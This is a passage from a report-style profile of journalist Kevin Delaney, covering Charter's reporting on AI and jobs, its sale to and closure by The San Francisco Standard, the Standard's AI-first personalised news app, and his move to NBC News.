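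Overall, Delaney observed that executives were becoming more public about their fears of large job losses. *'Jobs, jobs, jobs' the AI mantra in Davos*, a Reuters report in Dawn, gave a different impression of the same meeting. In it, executives accepted that jobs would disappear but expected new ones to replace them, and two said that companies would use AI as an excuse for layoffs they were planning anyway. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, pointed to work for plumbers, electricians and steelworkers building AI infrastructure, though he has an obvious commercial interest in that view. Shontell (2026), in *CEOs at Davos were split on how bad the AI job wipeout*, described the executives as divided, which seems the fairest summary, since Delaney himself had quoted people on both sides.

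The most useful evidence in his article came from Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist. He had found a 16% fall in employment, relative to other workers, among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, up from 13% a few months earlier. This is not a 16% fall in all jobs for young people, and other causes could account for some of it. The finding gives some support to Delaney's concern about entry-level work, but it is far from showing that a fifth or more of the whole workforce will lose their jobs.

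Dimon's remark about bans concerned regulation, but Delaney was only reporting Dimon's opinion. Research for this report found no statement by Delaney on catastrophic risk from AI, AI regulation or alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. TIME's lists show 27 of his articles from October 2022 to February 2026, and none has a title on these subjects. Those articles are only a small part of what he wrote for Charter, and the lack of such titles isn't evidence of a view in either direction.

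### Meetings

Delaney also wrote a briefing for Charter's paying members headlined "How AI is making meetings more dysfunctional". Rebecca Hinds, who leads the Work AI Institute at the workplace software company Glean, has made a similar argument. She told Charter in 2026 that a good meeting is one that people schedule and attend intentionally and that an email could not have replaced. She thinks most meetings fall short of this. In Allwork.Space's *The future of work demands fewer smarter meetings with Rebecca Hinds* (2026), she said she expected AI to produce more bad meetings unless people used it deliberately, because they would lean on it as a crutch. An automatic note-taker, for example, could make it easier to keep holding a meeting that nobody needs to attend.

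An article from the American Association for Physician Leadership makes nearly the opposite complaint, that teams waste an opportunity by leaving AI out of their meetings. It describes a workshop leader called Marc, who was skilled with AI but admitted he had never thought of using it in teamwork. The article argues that AI could have helped his group before, during and after the session. Both sides could be right, because Hinds objects to careless use and Marc's group hadn't used AI at all. But the evidence is thin, consisting of a prediction from Hinds and an anecdote about one workshop. Delaney saw benefits from AI in other parts of working life, and another of his briefings was headed "How AI is unlocking remote work for blue-collar workers".

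### Sale and closure

The San Francisco Standard bought Charter in the summer of 2025 for an undisclosed price. The venture capitalist Michael Moritz had started The Standard, a local news site, in 2021. Accounts differ on the month of the deal, but the announcement came on 30 June. Roush reported the deal that day, and Underscore SF's *Billionaire-Founded SF Publication Sees Yet Another Editor-in-Chief Step Into Role* gives the same date. Charter had 10 staff and 100,000 newsletter subscribers, and The Standard had about 60 employees. Delaney became The Standard's editor in chief and continued to run Charter.

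The whole Charter team, including Lauf and Grau, joined The Standard, according to MediaPost's *'The San Francisco Standard' Takes Over 'Charter'*. The Standard planned to continue Charter's newsletter and publish more for its own readers about AI's effect on jobs. It called the purchase a bet on the idea that "San Francisco shapes the way the world works". Delaney similarly wrote that AI was changing work even more profoundly and that the deal would put Charter "on the scene of that transformation".

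The arrangement lasted less than 17 months. On 11 November 2026, Roush reported that The Standard was closing Charter and would offer its employees separation packages. A spokesperson said The Standard was proud of what the team had built and called the closure a "strategic" decision about its future focus. This explanation doesn't show whether Charter was losing money. Delaney had left earlier in the year and was about to join NBC News, according to Editor & Publisher's *Kevin Delaney joins NBC News to lead digital content and subscriptions* (2026).

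The Standard may have decided fairly late to close Charter, which was still advertising on 3 June for a reporter to cover AI and work (Roush, 2026, *Charter/SF Standard seeks an AI and work reporter*). Between then and the end of July, Charter published 14 more articles through TIME, none of them by Delaney. It closed three years after Delaney told Wotapka, in December 2023, that he hoped that in five years its team would have grown and millions of people would be thriving at work because of its research.

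## AI in the newsroom: The San Francisco Standard and NBC News

Delaney moved to San Francisco in 2025 to become editor in chief of The Standard, the local news site that had just bought Charter. The Standard's founder and main backer, Michael Moritz, had spent nearly four decades at the venture capital firm Sequoia, where his investments included Google, PayPal and YouTube. He has said he started the site because he "couldn't find out" what was happening in the Bay Area as local news outlets declined, according to TheWrap. The previous editor, Julie Makinen, had left in 2024, so The Standard had apparently gone at least six months without one.

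Delaney also took over a publication that already charged its readers. In December 2024 Semafor reported that The Standard was introducing a metered paywall, with membership at $90 a year. An invitation-only tier, similar to a social club, was $900. The Standard needed people to keep paying, though it also sold sponsorship.

### Editing The Standard

Some local suspicion of The Standard was about its owner, Moritz. Underscore SF, a small site hostile to The Standard, complained that the publication had run an opinion piece supporting Joel Engardio, a city supervisor. Together SF, a political group Moritz had previously funded, had endorsed Engardio. The piece appeared before Delaney took over, so it isn't evidence about his editing.

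By February 2026 The Standard had 63 staff. That month Delaney hired John Mulholland, a former editor of The Guardian's US edition, as managing editor in charge of daily news. In a memo reproduced in *SF Standard hires Mulholland as managing editor* (Roush, 2026), Delaney wrote that he wanted journalism that "resonates well beyond its home city".

In San Francisco that largely meant covering technology. The Standard hired Caroline O'Donovan from The Washington Post to write about AI and the big technology companies (Roush, 2026, *SF Standard hires O'Donovan to cover tech*). A technology editor from the Post and a reporter from Semafor followed. In October The Standard hired Theo Baker, who had written a book about Stanford, to write a column on AI and the people building it. Baker would also spend part of his time on The Standard's app and newsroom tools (Roush, 2026, *SF Standard hires Baker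 to cover Silicon Valley*).

It isn't clear whether Delaney also became joint chief executive of The Standard. The Lenfest Institute's *Lenfest AI Fellow spotlight* (2026), a profile dated 19 October, calls him "editor-in-chief and co-CEO". In February the institute had identified Griffin Gaffney, a co-founder of The Standard, as chief executive. *SF Standard hires Jones as tech reporter* (Roush, 2026), dated 3 August, calls Delaney only editor in chief. NBC News did the same in its memo of 27 October, although it mentioned that he had been chief executive of Quartz and Charter. He may have taken the second title late in his time at The Standard, but a single profile is weak evidence.

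### The case for an AI-first app

The Standard had no mobile app when Delaney arrived. He thought a good one would get subscribers into the habit of using The Standard, which would make them more likely to keep paying. He decided to use the app to try out what he called an AI-first news interface, in which AI selects and assembles reporting for each reader.

The money came from the Lenfest Institute, a non-profit that supports local journalism and owns The Philadelphia Inquirer. On 18 February 2026 the institute announced a $150,000 grant to The Standard to develop and test the app over the next year (Lenfest Institute, 2026). As a condition of the grant, The Standard had to share what it learned with other news organisations.

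The institute distinguishes between "Mode 1", in which a newsroom uses AI to do existing work more efficiently, and "Mode 2", in which it experiments with new kinds of product. The Standard was already doing plenty of Mode 1 work. It used AI for research, monitoring public information and editing audio and video, and it had made a chatbot that answered questions about the city charter. Staff had also built a calculator for sports contracts and used AI to look for stories in large batches of documents, according to the notes for *Kevin Delaney & Jim Friedlich*, an episode of Newsroom Robots, a podcast about AI in journalism.

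Delaney wanted to go further because he saw limits in the article format. An article is the same for everyone, whatever they already know, and it leaves out much of what the reporter gathered. If the app had access to reporters' interviews, notes and quotations, AI could use some of that material to answer a reader's questions. He also argued that people follow particular stories rather than sections of a newspaper. The project's name for this was "personalized obsessions". Editors had chosen the Obsessions at Quartz, whereas the app would try to work out each reader's own.

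In Gazetteer SF's *San Francisco Standard is going 'AI-native'*, Jim Friedlich, the Lenfest Institute's chief executive, also argued that readers would rely entirely on technology companies' chatbots if news organisations didn't offer AI services of their own. He said hundreds of millions of people were already using AI to look for information and news.

This resembles the argument in Delaney's 2007 memo, but his solution had changed. An app gives a publisher a more direct connection to its readers than Google or social networks do, though it still depends on Apple's store and on other companies' AI models. Other publishers were reaching the same conclusion. Axios' *New York Post launches "Hamilton" AI chatbot* (2026) described a chatbot and personalised briefings in the paper's apps, and attributed the wider trend to falling traffic from search and social media.

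### How the app works

The Standard built the app with Bit Bit Press, a startup that makes AI-based publishing software. The Standard's team included Daniel Lee, who had designed Quartz's iPhone app. The two companies signed the contract in mid-January, according to OpenAI's *How The San Francisco Standard is building an AI-first local news experience* (2026), and released the first version to subscribers in early April. Delaney told the Lenfest Institute that the speed surprised him most.

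Subscribers who open the app see an AI-written briefing based on their interests, location and reading habits. The interests can be as narrow as "ocean swimming" or "Berkeley restaurants". Someone who follows both might get the same morning summary of city news as a neighbour, but with a story about a beach and a restaurant recommendation after it.

Small interactive blocks called modules appear below the briefing and add to a story. They can use The Standard's archive to answer questions a reader is likely to have or to introduce people in the news. One module, about city supervisor Bilal Mahmood, included questions and answers on a bill he had sponsored to protect the city's LGBTQ residents from the effects of other states' laws.

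Subscribers can also send in news tips. Editors review each one before it enters the "knowledge base", the store of material that the AI draws on. Delaney has suggested that the app might eventually rate contributors, as Uber rates its passengers, so that editors would give more weight to people whose earlier tips were accurate. The Standard was building tools for reporters to add notes, transcripts and recordings to the same store, again with an editor's approval.

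The developers create new features by writing prompts, which are instructions to an AI model in ordinary language. Delaney's example is a prompt that tells the system to:

1. identify a person The Standard often covers
2. make a card with the person's photo, name and a short biography
3. add a button that leads to more coverage.

To make a card for Mahmood, the system would first have to find his name recurring in the archive. It would then have to identify his job and the main things he had done, summarize them in a few lines and add a matching photograph. The button would bring up other articles about him. Once the prompt worked for Mahmood, it could produce cards for the mayor or a football coach without anyone designing each one. Delaney said The Standard could now create and refine a feature in minutes, when until recently it would have taken weeks or months.

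Each step could also go wrong. Two people might share a name, which was the problem Abigail Wilson had with Google in Delaney's 2007 story. A biography based on old articles might list a job the person has since left. A card about someone who is often in the news because of a criminal charge could mention the charge but omit the acquittal. An editor could easily correct one such card, but checking hundreds would be much harder, particularly if developers can add a new type of card in an afternoon.

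Delaney's main protection against errors is to "ground" the AI in The Standard's own journalism, giving the model the relevant reporting so that it doesn't have to rely on its training. This should greatly reduce invented facts, but a model can still misread an article or combine two true statements into a false one. According to the published descriptions, editors check what goes into the knowledge base. The descriptions don't include a check of each briefing before a subscriber reads it, which would hardly be practical when every reader gets a different one.

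Gazetteer SF also described a different approach at The Plain Dealer in Ohio, where some reporters no longer write their articles. They hand over notes and interviews, and an "AI rewrite specialist" produces a draft. The paper's editor, Chris Quinn, says this leaves more time for reporting. This arrangement changes reporters' jobs more than anything Delaney has proposed, but it still produces one article that everyone can read and an editor can correct. Mistakes in a personal briefing might be seen by only one person, who may have no reason to doubt them.

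### What the evidence shows so far

Delaney told the Lenfest Institute that The Standard had seen "really high engagement among subscribers". He gave no figures in the profile, and there seem to be no public numbers for how many subscribers use the app, how often they open it or whether they cancel less. There is no public error rate either. In May 2026, about a month after the launch, the app's App Store listing showed a score of 5.0 out of 5 from eight ratings. The app was available only for the iPhone.

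Some publishers release such figures. After relaunching its app, the news company Straight Arrow News reported 50% more page views, 26% more sessions per user and 27% more engaged time per user, according to Brooker in *'Unbiased' US news publisher believes app is key*. These figures are self-reported and don't include the size of the original audience, but they are more informative than a general statement about engagement.

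Even a high figure from The Standard would need careful reading, because the subscribers who install a new app are probably the keenest and would have read a lot anyway. A better test would be to offer the app to a random selection of subscribers and compare their renewal rate with that of the rest. Press Gazette reported that SFGate, a rival site, charges $4.99 a month for its app while its website stays free, so SFGate will find it easier to measure demand for its app. The Standard's app comes with a subscription, which makes any effect on sales hard to separate from everything else that makes people subscribe.

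Personalisation also requires data about readers. According to the App Store listing, the app might collect a user's location, search history and usage data and link them to the user's identity. Such collection is common for this kind of app, but Delaney would have known the objections to it, having approved the Journal's "What They Know" series on online privacy.

Outside criticism of the app itself is hard to find. Gazetteer SF, which competes with The Standard and has chosen not to use AI, reported in February that journalists were still hotly debating AI. Gaffney declined to tell Gazetteer his views on AI and journalism or give examples of how The Standard might use AI. The article appeared before the app launched, so it couldn't cover the results.

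Most of the detailed accounts come from organisations with an interest in the project's success. OpenAI and Microsoft together gave $5 million in grants and $5 million in software credits to start the Lenfest programme, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). In September 2026 OpenAI alone added another $10 million, half of it in credits, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*. OpenAI had published an admiring article about Delaney's app in June, in which it disclosed that it funds Lenfest and said The Standard was testing several companies' models as well as ChatGPT. Sonali Verma, who wrote the Lenfest profile, works on the programme, and Lenfest also sponsored the podcast episode. Their descriptions of the app may still be accurate, but they are a poor source for whether it works.

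The Standard also has a possible conflict of interest, because its reporters cover OpenAI while OpenAI's money helps pay for its app. No evidence has emerged that the grant affected coverage, and $150,000 is a small sum for a newsroom of 63 people. Ben Werdmuller took part in the programme as a technology director at the investigative newsroom ProPublica. In *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding*, Werdmuller (2026) writes that he never felt he had to give up ProPublica's extremely careful approach to AI. He also describes himself as far from an AI enthusiast, which makes his account more persuasive, though it concerns ProPublica and not The Standard.

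### NBC News

On 27 October 2026, several months before the Lenfest project was due to end, NBC News announced that it had hired Delaney. The staff memo, published by Talking Biz News, credited him with leading the creation of The Standard's "AI-powered news app". As head of digital content and subscription, he oversees Tom Namako, who leads digital publishing, and Hanna Helin, who leads AI initiatives. He is also to work closely with the heads of the audience team and TODAY Digital, the online side of NBC's morning programme.

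Delaney reports to both Catherine Kim, who oversees editorial and content at NBC News, and Sat Brainch, the chief business officer of NBCUniversal News Group. The arrangement fits his job, which involves both journalism and revenue. NBC News has a large digital audience and wants more of it to pay as traditional television loses viewers, according to Katz (2026), in *NBC News Taps Quartz Co-Founder Kevin Delaney to Lead Digital Content, Subscriptions*.

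Chris Berend, NBC News's chief digital officer, had left a few months earlier after seven years with the company (Knapp, 2026, *NBC News Chief Digital Officer Chris Berend to Exit After 7 Years*). Delaney may have taken on some of Berend's work, but the memo describes his position as new and doesn't mention Berend.

There seems to be no public confirmation that Delaney started at NBC News on 16 November as planned, and no public statement of what he intends to do there. The memo mentions "direct-to-consumer offerings" and new opportunities for growth, but does not say whether NBC News intends to build anything like The Standard's app.
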